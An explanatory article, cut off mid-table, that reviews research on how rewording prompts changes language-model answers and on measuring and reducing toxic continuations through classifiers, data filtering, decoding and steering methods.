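Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*, tested for oversensitivity. They searched for rewordings that kept an input's meaning but changed a model's prediction, then generalised them into replacement rules that worked on many inputs. One such rule might turn "What is" into "What's" in every question. A rule that changes many answers is better evidence of a systematic fault than a single changed answer, which could be a fluke. The rules caused four times as many mistakes as the bugs that human experts found. Adding reworded examples to the training data significantly reduced the errors without lowering accuracy.

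### Measuring the effect of wording

Different measures can give very different impressions of the same results. Suppose a model answers five questions, each in ten wordings, by greedy decoding:

| Question | Wordings 1–5 | Wordings 6–9 | Wording 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right |
| B | right | wrong | wrong |
| C | wrong | right | right |
| D | right | right | wrong |
| E | wrong | wrong | wrong |
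| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 40% |

The most common measure is the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst wordings. Here it is 20 points, but without wording 10 it would be zero, even though the model answers B and C differently under wordings 1 and 6. Adding more wordings also never shrinks the spread, so studies that tried different numbers of them are hard to compare.

Another measure is how often the answer changes with the wording. Across the five questions, 11 of the 45 answers to wordings 2 to 10 differ from the answer to wording 1 of the same question, a rate of 24%. Counted by question, the rate is 60%, since the answers to three of the five questions changed from right to wrong or back at least once.

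Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, estimates how much a comparison of overall accuracy misses:

$$1-\frac{\text{spread in overall accuracy}}{\text{average spread per question}}$$

A question has a spread of 1 if the model gets it right under some wordings and wrong under others, and 0 otherwise. The average in the example is 0.6, so the formula gives 1 − 0.2/0.6, or about 67%. Sadrieh found an average of 54% across 11 datasets and four models with up to 8 billion parameters. More than half of the variation therefore came from particular combinations of question and wording, and rewriting a generally bad prompt would not remove it.

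The model gets question E wrong under every wording, which makes it look perfectly stable. To avoid this, Sadrieh measures variation only on questions that the model answers correctly under at least one wording.

With sampling, a model may also give different answers to exactly the same text. Suppose it answers correctly 90% of the time under one wording and 50% of the time under another. One answer to each wording will disagree in 50% of trials. But two answers to the same wording will disagree in 18% of trials for the first wording and 50% for the second, an average of 34%. Only the remaining 16 points come from the change of wording. For any two probabilities *p* and *q* of a correct answer, the excess disagreement is

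$$\bigl[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\bigr]-\bigl[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\bigr]=(p-q)^2$$

A test that samples each wording only once cannot separate the two.

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, compared the effect of rewording with sampling noise. They asked four open models to rate their agreement with up to 239 policy statements on a scale from 1 to 7, and collected 30 answers to each version at a temperature of 0.8. Some versions changed only the grammar, such as from active to passive. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, these changes typically moved the average answer by 0.63 to 1.23 points, depending on the type of rewrite. Repeated answers to the same text typically differed by 0.24 to 0.42 points, so sampling noise does not explain the effect. The content of the statements mattered more, as answers to different statements typically differed by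 2.10 to 2.31 points.

They also included rewrites that reversed a statement's meaning, which test for overstability. A model that agrees with a policy should disagree with its negation. Depending on the model and the type of rewrite, between 0% and 27% of answers failed to reverse position. Larger models made fewer of these errors, but they also took clear positions less often, and Huang and colleagues counted only pairs in which the model took a clear position on both versions. Leaving out the borderline cases may have removed many of the statements on which a small shift would have changed the answer.

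### Reports of large effects

Studies published by 2024 found very large differences in results between prompts that mean the same. In a test called FormatSpread, Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. Sadrieh recounts that accuracy differed by up to 76 points between equivalent formats, though this is the most extreme result and a poor guide to the typical difference.

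Moran Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, using over 6.5 million instances. The paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking. On a leaderboard that uses one prompt for every model, some models may therefore rank higher because they happen to suit that prompt.

Cao and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model scored 9.38% with its worst prompts and 45.48 points more with its best. Using a larger model did not help, as the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter version to 0.156 for the 70-billion one. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports that the worst prompts were also often unpredictable. Someone who writes a single prompt cannot know how well an equivalent one would have worked.

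Later work found that changing one character in a prompt could change a model's accuracy. Prompts for multiple-choice tests often contain several solved examples, and Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 different characters as separators between them. On MMLU, the choice of separator changed accuracy by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. Changing the separator could put any of these models in first place.

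OpenAI's GPT-4o had an even larger spread, from 32.97% with a question mark to 78.59% with "@". But its average was 69.30%, with a standard deviation of 8.80 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Most separators therefore worked about equally well. Telling the model which separator to expect raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B by 14.2 points. Perhaps part of the difficulty was working out where one example ended and the next began.

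Sensitivity to wording can also be useful. Wahle trained models to recognise and produce specific types of paraphrase, then used them to rewrite instructions. The new instructions improved results by an average of 6.4% in title generation, 6.3% in summarisation and 6.0% in text completion.

Inconsistent answers matter more in medicine. Alkaeed tested older general models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and specialised medical models. Given a prompt describing a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, one model diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When the vocabulary changed, it gave the same diagnosis but no longer used the requested format. When the sentence order changed, it diagnosed pulmonary oedema, or fluid in the lungs. The models generally handled simple synonyms but did worse with reordered sentences and misleading context.

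However, some of the medical rewrites were not true paraphrases. Alkaeed describes automatically replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body's internal sounds) with "stethoscope". If a rewrite changes the information about the patient, a different answer may be reasonable. Sadrieh removed similar problems by hand from an existing collection of prompts. One prompt asked what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for. The expected answer was "other location", which nobody could guess without knowing the dataset's categories.

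### Rigid scoring

Some of the apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flaw or Artifact?* that many studies don't use the model's full answer to a multiple-choice question. Instead, they count the listed option with the highest probability as the model's choice.

Suppose the correct option is C. After one prompt, the model gives "C" a probability of 0.85 as the next token. After another, it would write "The answer is C", so its next-token probabilities might be 0.97 for "The", 0.006 for "A" and 0.004 for "C". The program would choose A and mark the model wrong, although the model would have written the correct answer after both prompts.

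Hua and colleagues gave seven models 12 differently worded prompts for each of six benchmarks. They scored the responses in the usual way and also had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each response matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across prompts was 28 points with the usual scoring and about 0.5 with the judge. Using GPT-4o mini as the judge gave almost the same results.

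The table covers the three multiple-choice benchmarks. The first two numeric columns show how well the rankings of four open models agreed across prompts, where 1 means the order never changed. For the last column, human annotators marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank agreement, usual scoring | Rank agreement, judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 prompts |
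|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

So rigid scoring exaggerated the problem on all three. But model rankings on GPQA, the hardest of them, still changed considerably, and almost half of its questions were marked differently under different prompts, as were 27% of questions across all six benchmarks. People marked these answers and the models used greedy decoding, so neither rigid scoring nor random sampling explains the changes. A question counts as changed if even one of the 12 prompts gives a different result, so the rate for any two prompts would be lower. Hua and colleagues conclude that wording has minimal impact on correctness, which fits overall accuracy much better than individual answers.

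Better scoring is sometimes possible without a language model. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the usual scoring program already recognises equivalent expressions, and it ranked the models about as consistently as the language model judge did.

Comparing option probabilities can also hide sensitivity. In Sadrieh's experiments, the gap between the best and worst prompts was smaller with this method than when the models had to write an answer. A model can make mistakes in writing an answer that ranking fixed options does not reveal. The models in these experiments had been trained on similar tasks and usually answered in the expected form, which may be why the method did not exaggerate their sensitivity.

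Newer models may also be less sensitive to carefully checked paraphrases. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two things to deal with first, such as a dog standing safely in shallow water or an e-book reader that had fallen into it. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of 285 questions. Two other models then checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and all the constraints, sounded natural and changed the wording substantially, which left 262 pairs.

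Each model answered every version four times. The table shows how often it chose the person or animal, with the change in percentage points:

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.69% | 11.74% | −2.96 (−6.30 to +0.28) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.37% | 19.47% | +2.10 (−4.82 to +9.06) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.70% | 15.65% | −1.05 (−5.64 to +3.78) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.63% | 73.00% | −5.63 (−22.27 to +9.78) |

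None of the changes is statistically reliable, but the interval for Jev, a system that picks an option instead of writing text, includes a drop of 22 points. Like the spread, the comparison uses totals, which would stay the same if rewording moved 20 answers towards the dog and 20 towards the e-book reader.

The study also tested whether the models' answers changed when the meaning did. In ten further scenes, the person or animal was in real danger and the object was not. In these scenes, all nine models in the main study chose the person or animal at least 85% of the time. Their stability under paraphrase is therefore unlikely to come simply from insensitivity to details.

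### Why equivalent prompts can lead to different answers

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) offer a mathematical explanation. At each layer, a network represents the text so far as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Two paraphrases produce hidden states $h_0$ and $h_1$, which differ by $\Delta h=h_1-h_0$. Liu and Chu ask how much this difference can change the log probability of a particular next token, such as the correct answer.

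A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a complicated function near one point by a straight line. It needs only the gradient *g*, which describes how quickly the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes:

$$\Delta\log p\approx g\cdot\Delta h$$

The product on the right multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size cannot exceed the product of their lengths:

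$$|g\cdot\Delta h|\le\|g\|\,\|\Delta h\|$$

If either length is close to zero, the approximation allows almost no change in the token's probability, so Liu and Chu measured both in models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between paraphrases grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to keep the limit on the probability change low. They contrast this with ResNet, an image classifier in which pictures of the same class moved closer together through much of the network.

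A large change is possible when the limit is high, but not guaranteed. Suppose the gradient is (0.3, −0.4), with a length of 0.5, and the hidden states differ by (3, −4), with a length of 5. The limit is then 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The log probability rises by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, which makes the token about 12 times as likely. If the difference is (4, 3) instead, its length and the limit are the same, but the log probability changes by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, because the hidden state has moved in a direction that does not affect this token's probability.

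The comparison with ResNet is also uneven. Liu and Chu scaled ResNet's vectors to the same length before measuring distances but used unscaled hidden states for the language models. Hidden states usually grow in later layers, so the distance between two of them can increase even as their directions become more similar. A linear approximation is also most reliable for small differences, and 70 may not be small. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation can introduce errors.

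They also found that, within each family of models, those with a higher average limit scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. When they forced the hidden states of two paraphrases to match at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell. This supports the idea that the distance between hidden states contributes to sensitivity, although one would expect matching states to produce more similar outputs. It does not explain why training left the states apart.

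The measurements may still help predict which edits are risky. Changing the order of tokens generally moved hidden states further than replacing a token with a synonym. In Qwen1.5 4B, typing errors moved them more than stray spaces and punctuation did, and paraphrases moved them least. A misspelling can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase that replaces one to three words leaves most tokens unchanged.

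### Training on many wordings

The simplest remedy during training is to show the model several wordings of each example with the same correct answer. Sadrieh compared ways of doing this on 48 datasets, each with several human-written prompt templates, then tested the models on 11 datasets with tasks they had not seen. The models were two versions of Llama and two of Qwen, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

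Mixing all the wordings at random raised the average score of every model by 1.4 to 4.1 points over training on a single wording. The score measures how closely the words of an answer match a reference answer. Models trained on more wordings also trained for more steps, which could explain some of the gain, although longer training did not help in Sadrieh's early tests. Random mixing did not reliably make the answers to individual questions more consistent.

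One reason may be that training on different wordings changes the model's weights in conflicting ways. The gradient of the loss indicates whether training should raise or lower each weight, and by how much. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients for at least two wordings of the same examples had opposite signs for 57% of the weights. Averaging the gradients across wordings cancelled about a fifth of their size.

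Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, resolves these conflicts in three steps. First, it sets the smallest 20% of values in each wording's gradient to zero. Then, for each weight, it adds up the remaining values to see whether the sum is positive or negative. Finally, it averages only the values with that sign. Suppose five wordings give one weight the values 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.2. Their ordinary average is 0.2. Their sum is positive, so Prompt-TIES averages only 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which gives 0.5. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops random values instead of the smallest ones in the first step.

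On the two small models, both methods roughly halved the variation in scores across wordings of the same question. Accuracy fell somewhat on Llama 3.2 1B, but on Qwen3 0.6B these methods also had the best accuracy. The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models, which were trained with LoRA, a method that updates only a small set of added weights. Sadrieh suspects that LoRA was the reason, but model size and training method changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

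A model can become more consistent by repeating a wrong answer. Sadrieh examined six questions that the model had answered especially inconsistently after ordinary mixed training. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them consistently under every wording, but one of those four answers was wrong. The new methods also did little for prompts that worked badly on most questions. Across all the training methods, the gap between the best and worst prompts remained between 34% and 57% of average performance, depending on the model.

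Another approach adds a penalty when two wordings lead to different probabilities. The version that Sadrieh tested, known as PPCL, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

The divergence is zero when two wordings give the same probabilities. If one wording gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives each 0.5, it is about 0.10. PPCL had the best results of any method on Llama 3.1 8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single wording. On the Llama models, it made the probabilities more similar across wordings for tasks seen in training, but not for new tasks.

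PPCL also keeps teacher forcing, so during training an early difference between the model's predictions for two wordings cannot affect its later predictions. When the model writes its own answers, the two wordings may lead to different first tokens, and the answers can then diverge further. Exposure bias could make oversensitivity worse then. Sadrieh's results cannot show whether it does, because most of the test answers were so short that the first token largely decided them. Lin, Jwalapuram and Joty, by contrast, used their word-replacement test on methods designed to reduce exposure bias.

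## Toxic continuations

Language models produce abuse partly because the text people write, which the models are trained on, contains it. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran a toxicity classifier over the web text used to train GPT-2 and rated 4.3% of the documents as toxic. At least 40,000 of the training documents were linked from a single forum that Reddit quarantined. Even an accurate model of such text will therefore sometimes write abuse.

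A hostile prefix makes abuse much more likely. Suppose 3% of documents are abusive, and a certain insult is 50 times as common in them as in other documents. Once the insult appears in the prefix, the odds that the document is abusive are

$$\frac{0.03}{0.97}\times 50\approx 1.55$$

or a probability of about 61%, so a good predictor should expect more abuse to follow. The calculation is the same whether a person or the model wrote the insult. Mirroring a hostile tone therefore does not require exposure bias, although a model that samples one insult by chance becomes more likely to write another.

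Toxic text after a harmless prompt is a different problem because the model introduces abuse that the user never wanted, as when an email program completes "My new neighbours are" with an insult. The line between harmless and hostile prompts is not always clear, because some prompts look harmless but lead towards swearing. Gehman's team found 327 prompts that led to a highly toxic continuation from every model they tested. Some of these prompts were toxic themselves, while others contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

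### Measuring toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues took their prompts from an open copy of GPT-2's training data. They scored its sentences with Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from the Google company Jigsaw, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale so that toxic sentences would not be too rare. The first half of each sentence became a prompt. About 22,000 prompts scored at least 0.5 and counted as toxic, and about 77,000 counted as non-toxic.

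Each model then wrote 25 continuations of every prompt, up to 20 tokens long, by nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. The table works through both with invented scores and only four continuations per prompt:

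| Prompt | Scores | Highest score | Any score of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My new neighbours are" | 0.10, 0.05, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | yes |
| "The meeting began with" | 0.30, 0.45, 0.20, 0.41 | 0.45 | no |
| "He told me I was full of" | 0.02, 0.04, 0.91, 0.55 | 0.91 | yes |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.45 + 0.91) / 3, or 0.66, and the toxicity probability is 2/3, or 67%. Yet only three of the twelve continuations are toxic. Both measures describe the worst of several attempts, so they rise with the number of attempts. If each continuation has a probability *r* of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is

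$$1-(1-r)^{25}$$

which is already 22% when *r* is 1%.

The table shows some of the results from 2020:

| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 0.71 | 0.49 | 82% | 44% |

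GPT-3 was no less toxic than GPT-2 Small, although it had over a thousand times as many parameters. CTRL, a model that writes in a chosen style, produced clearly less toxic text than the other models when it wrote in Wikipedia's style without a prompt. With prompts, choosing that style helped much less than one might expect, so the prompts must account for much of the toxicity.

In a recent replication, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026), GPT-2 Small wrote one continuation per prompt, and 4.2% of them were toxic. If every prompt carried that same risk, 25 attempts per prompt would give a toxicity probability of 66%. The original study measured 48% for non-toxic prompts. A lower figure makes sense if some prompts are much riskier than others, because repeated attempts at a safe prompt add little. The two studies also used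 different selections of prompts.

Mirroring is clear in larger models. *GLaM* (2021) tested a Google model and found that the toxicity of a continuation closely followed that of its prompt. The human-written sentences in the dataset show no such pattern, because toxicity usually appeared in only one half of a sentence. But this does not prove that models mirror more than people do, because Gehman and colleagues chose the sentences by their overall toxicity. A toxic sentence with a harmless first half must get its score from the second half, so this selection made toxic endings after harmless beginnings unusually common.

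### What toxicity classifiers get wrong

Much of this research depends on Perspective API. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active only until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. After it closes, nobody will be able to score new text in the same way or check old scores. To preserve a basis for comparison, the team has published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

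Old and new scores were hard to compare even before the closure, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues describe an earlier study that rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on another benchmark. A new model could therefore appear safer than an old one just because its developers tested it later.

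The scores are also difficult to interpret. Gehman and colleagues treat a score as the probability that a text is toxic. However, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a sample in which half of the comments were toxic, and toxic text is much rarer than that on the web. Suppose a comment scores 0.7 and comes from a collection in which 3% of comments are toxic. If the collection otherwise resembles Jigsaw's sample, the odds that the comment is toxic are

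$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.03}{0.97}\approx 0.072$$

or a probability of about 7%.

The classifier makes more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 human-written documents and 100 GPT-2 continuations themselves, and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents and 80% of the continuations. Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence of more systematic errors. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later studies found that Perspective too often flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs. It also rated an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

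Quoted and implicit abuse are hard to classify because the classifier receives only a short text, with no information about who wrote it or about whom. It might give a high score to "He called her a parasite, and nobody should talk about people that way", although the writer is objecting to the insult. "Families like theirs never really fit in here" might score low because it contains no rude words. A language model can therefore improve its score by avoiding any mention of gay people, or by expressing contempt politely.

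The main alternatives have similar problems. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. Newer classifiers such as Llama Guard are language models that take a written definition of harmful content in their input. Researchers can therefore state what they want to measure, but the results depend on how they word the definition.

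### Instruction tuning and preference training

Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using Perspective to score the output. The table shows the toxicity probability for two pairs:

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.75% | 20.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.79% | 2.58% |
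| Mistral 7B | 99.50% | 21.67% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.26% | 4.67% |

After non-toxic prompts, the tuned versions had toxicity rates 87% and 78% lower than the base models. After toxic prompts, their rates were only 36% and 20% lower. So the later training stages did much more to prevent unprovoked toxicity than to stop the models from mirroring toxic prompts.

These percentages are probably shares of prompts with a toxic continuation, as in Gehman's measure. Zhang and colleagues describe them as average toxicity scores, but that would make Llama 3.1 8B's average on toxic prompts 0.99, which is impossible because the expected maximum in the same results is 0.84. The models tested were small open ones from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often today's leading chatbots produce abuse.

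The comparison cannot separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference training, but other experiments tested preference training directly. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained several base models with DPO on 2,000 pairs of texts, then measured the average Detoxify score of the models' continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.427 to 0.275, but Qwen3 8B improved only from 0.452 to 0.392. Perplexity rose by 10% for Llama and 6% for Qwen.

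Duan and colleagues also cite research suggesting that DPO trains a model to bypass the parts of the network that produce toxic text, without removing them. If so, an unusual prompt or further training could reactivate those parts.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can also remove toxic text before training. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this on very small models. In their training data, 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing these sentences significantly reduced the models' social bias and slightly lowered their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance by as much but reduced bias less, so the larger reduction came from removing toxic content. However, the experiment measured social bias rather than toxic output.

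Rewriting toxic passages keeps more of the data than removing them. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that training on a rewritten collection made models much less toxic but their text slightly worse. In the BabyLM experiment, by contrast, rewriting slightly improved performance but hardly reduced bias, perhaps because the rewriting model introduced its own biases.

Filtering also passes the classifier's errors on to the language model. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 2% of harmless documents in standard English and 10% of harmless documents in African American English. The dialect then makes up a smaller share of the training data than of the web, and the model may understand and write it less well. Hartmann and colleagues warn that this also happens to text about gay and transgender people, and that the damage is hard to detect if developers test the finished model with the same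 classifier. The classifier would not flag the missing text.

A model trained on little toxic text may also be bad at recognising it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found this. One of them, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), examined whether adding toxic text could make a model easier to detoxify later.

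Researchers trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model on the same filtered web text plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. They then applied several remedies, including a form of steering. It finds the 30 attention heads whose activity best separates toxic from harmless text and shifts their output in the harmless direction while the model writes.

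In the table, toxicity runs from 0 to 100. ToxiGen is a set of statements about minority groups, many of them hostile without being rude. The loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Training data and remedy | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
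| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic to begin with but less toxic after treatment. Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. It has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

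$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. Suppose the closest concept to toxicity is informal speech, with an overlap of 0.8. Moving the network's activity one unit away from toxicity then also moves it 0.8 units away from informal speech. In a toy network, adding examples of a rare pattern reduced its entanglement. Li and colleagues expect 4chan text to do the same for toxicity, which would let steering act on it with fewer side effects.

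The benefit of steering depends on the test. Medium steering on the 4chan model and strong steering on the clean model led to almost the same loss, so comparing them is fair. The 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Strong steering of the 4chan model gave the lowest toxicity, but it raised the loss to 3.23 and perplexity by 84%. The DPO results are more convincing because the 4chan model was less toxic on both tests at nearly the same loss.

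4chan differs from filtered web text in more than its toxicity, and its slang and short posts might account for some of the effect. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made the steered models more toxic again. These models were small, and the best share could be different for a larger one.

### Steering the choice of each token

A decoding rule can reduce toxicity without changing the model. The crudest rule bans a list of offensive words. When Gehman and colleagues did this with GPT-2, the toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts fell only from 48% to 43%. Further training on non-toxic documents reduced it to 23%. PPLM, a method that uses a classifier to adjust the network's activity at each token, reduced it to 17%, but took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2. The PPLM result also comes from 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, and generating fewer continuations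 itself lowers the chance that any of them is toxic.

DExperts, the method that Surana and colleagues replicated, uses two additional models. One, the expert, has had further training on non-toxic comments, and the other, the anti-expert, on toxic ones. At each token, DExperts combines their probabilities with those of the original model:

$$P(x)\propto P_{\text{base}}(x)\left(\frac{P_{\text{expert}}(x)}{P_{\text{anti}}(x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

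Suppose the prefix is "My new neighbours are" and α is 1.5, the value in the replication:

| Token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Base × (ratio)^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiots | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.011 |
| friendly | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.6 |

Steering changes "friendly" from two-thirds as likely as "idiots" to 144 times as likely. A token keeps its original weight if the expert and the anti-expert give it the same probability.

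In the replication, DExperts reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to zero but increased the average time per continuation from 0.2 to 2 seconds. The text had become repetitive with a higher α, so Surana and colleagues lowered α and added a repetition penalty. They did not measure fluency, so whether DExperts made the writing worse is unknown. The toxicity result is also less impressive because the expert and anti-expert were trained on comments released by Jigsaw, and Jigsaw's classifier was then used to measure toxicity.

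On prompts from ToxiGen, 1.5% of continuations were toxic. Surana and colleagues conclude that DExperts is weaker against implicit abuse, and suggest that its anti-expert was trained on too little of it. The expert and anti-expert may assign similar probabilities to the ordinary words in a polite stereotype. But there is no result for GPT-2 without DExperts on these prompts, so it is unclear how much DExperts helped. Perspective is also poor at detecting implicit abuse, so the true rate may be higher.

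Generation took 3.2 seconds on ToxiGen, which the team takes as a sign that DExperts does more work on difficult prompts. A simpler explanation is that these continuations could be 30 tokens long instead of 20, which would take about 3 seconds at the earlier speed.

### Removing toxic directions

Other methods try to find what represents toxicity inside the network and remove it. If a single direction *v* of length 1 represents toxicity, the method can subtract the part of a hidden state *h* that lies along it:

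$$h'=h-\beta\,(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Suppose *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0). With β at 0.5, the result is (1.5, 4), and with β at 1 it is (0, 4). The component at right angles to *v* stays the same. When several directions represent toxicity, the method reduces the component along each of them.

Duan and colleagues apply the idea to the weights, so that the edited parts of the network can no longer output anything along the toxic directions. They run 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and extract the main differences in activity at each layer. They then keep the directions that make words on a list of profanity and slurs more likely, and combine these into one set for the whole network. They had found that switching off the 500 most toxic individual components of a small Qwen3 model barely helped, because combinations of other components could produce the same words.

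The GLOSS method lowered the average toxicity of Qwen3 8B from 0.452 to 0.253 and raised perplexity from 10.60 to 11.38. As a control, removing the same number of random directions left toxicity about the same and raised perplexity to 13.83, so the choice of directions matters. However, a method in which the model checks its own output lowered toxicity slightly more, to 0.243, with almost no change in perplexity. On three other models, GLOSS did slightly better than this self-check.

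Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, change the model's last hidden state as it generates text, without changing its weights. To find toxic tokens, they mask each token in a toxic continuation and check whether the toxicity score drops. They then compute which changes to the hidden state would most increase the probability of those tokens, and remove part of the hidden state along the main directions of change.

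The basic method reduced the toxicity of Mistral 7B from 50.39% to 31.39% and raised its perplexity from 7.71 to 9.19. Applying it only when a classifier predicted toxicity worked better, with a toxicity of 28.60% and a perplexity of 8.58. The basic method barely changed the toxicity of GPT-2 Medium, from 54.25% to 53.93%. Singh and colleagues suggest that smaller models lack the capacity for this kind of control. A low toxicity score does not guarantee good writing. In one of their examples, the model replaced an insulting reply with a harmless one that ended by repeating "I'm a writer".

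### Steering selected attention heads

*CausalDetox*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), chooses which attention heads to steer by estimating whether they cause toxicity. A head whose activity only correlates with toxic text may help detect it, but changing that head may not prevent it. The paper uses the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the chance that the output would be toxic with a given feature and not toxic without it. Suppose 30 of 100 texts are toxic only when the feature is present, 20 are toxic either way, and 50 are never toxic. The probability is 0.3, because the feature makes no difference to the other 70.

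Wang and colleagues estimate a lower bound from ordinary examples because nobody can observe the same text both with and without the feature while holding all else equal. The estimate assumes that a second model can capture everything else that influences the heads, such as the topic. The causal claim therefore depends on that assumption as well as on the data.

On toxic statements derived from ToxiGen, steering the heads chosen by CausalDetox lowered the average toxicity of Llama 3 8B from 0.250 to 0.183 without raising perplexity. Steering heads chosen for how well they detect toxicity lowered it to 0.208. Two people also rated 60 outputs from each version and judged 24.0% of the original model's outputs toxic, compared with 20.3% after ordinary steering and 18.4% after CausalDetox. The difference between the two steering methods is about one output in 60, so this test provides little evidence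 that the new way of choosing heads is better.

Steering more heads, or steering them harder, can push toxicity close to zero by ruining the text. The table shows results on another dataset, with fluency ratings by GPT-4o mini on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Model | Heads steered | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | – | 0.475 | 13.00 | 1.47 |
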